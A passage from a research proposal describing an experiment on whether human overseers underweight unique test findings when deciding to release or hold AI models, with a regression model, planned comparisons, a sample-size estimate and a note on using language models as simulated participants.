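The weights come from comparing participants' answers with the evidence:

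logit q = a + p logit π + w_c L_c + w_u L_u

Here q is the participant's estimate of the chance of a flaw, π is the starting chance and logit is the logarithm of the odds. L_c is the sum of the logarithms of the likelihood ratios of the common results, and L_u is the same sum for the unique results. An ideal judge would have a equal to 0 and the other three coefficients equal to 1. A w_u below w_c would indicate a common-measures bias. A w_u below 1 would mean that the participant gives unique evidence too little weight, and a w_u above 1 would mean that they overreact to it.

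Participants would also decide whether to release or hold each model, and afterwards rank the tests by importance. *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data* (2026) used both methods for a different purpose. It inferred how much people cared about seven features from their choices, then asked them to rank those features. If overseers rank the unique findings highly but still release the models that have them, then rating a finding as important does not ensure that they act on it.

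Several comparisons would test the arguments for and against transfer:

| Comparison | Argument it tests |
|---|---|
| Participants see how often sound and flawed models pass each test, or only a description of it | Overseers neglect findings that they can't interpret |
| The finding reads like an incident report, or like a line of statistics, with the same likelihood ratio | Vivid findings escape neglect |
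| Participants decide freely, or write down beforehand which results would block a release | Written thresholds prevent neglect |
| Participants judge alone, or discuss the models and judge again | Several reviewers prevent neglect |

Participants who see only a description may reasonably disagree with the experimenter about how telling a test is. The experimenter can ask each participant how often sound and flawed models would pass it, and calculate from the answers what that person's estimate should have been. The written thresholds could borrow from *I think this is fair* (2025), in which people without a technical rule to follow chose their own fairness measures for an AI system and set a threshold for each.

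The experiment wouldn't need many participants, because each would judge many pairs. If, for example, the difference between w_c and w_u had a standard deviation of 0.6 across people, about 45 participants would give an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 0.25. Each comparison in the table would need more participants, because it tests for a difference between two groups.

Researchers could give the same cases to language models cheaply. Shao and colleagues paid $99.45 for 57,600 answers from four commercial models. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?* (2024) reran 156 published psychology and management experiments on language models using the original materials, a method that would suit Lipe and Salterio's case. A new case would be a better test, though, because the models' training data probably includes descriptions of the original finding.
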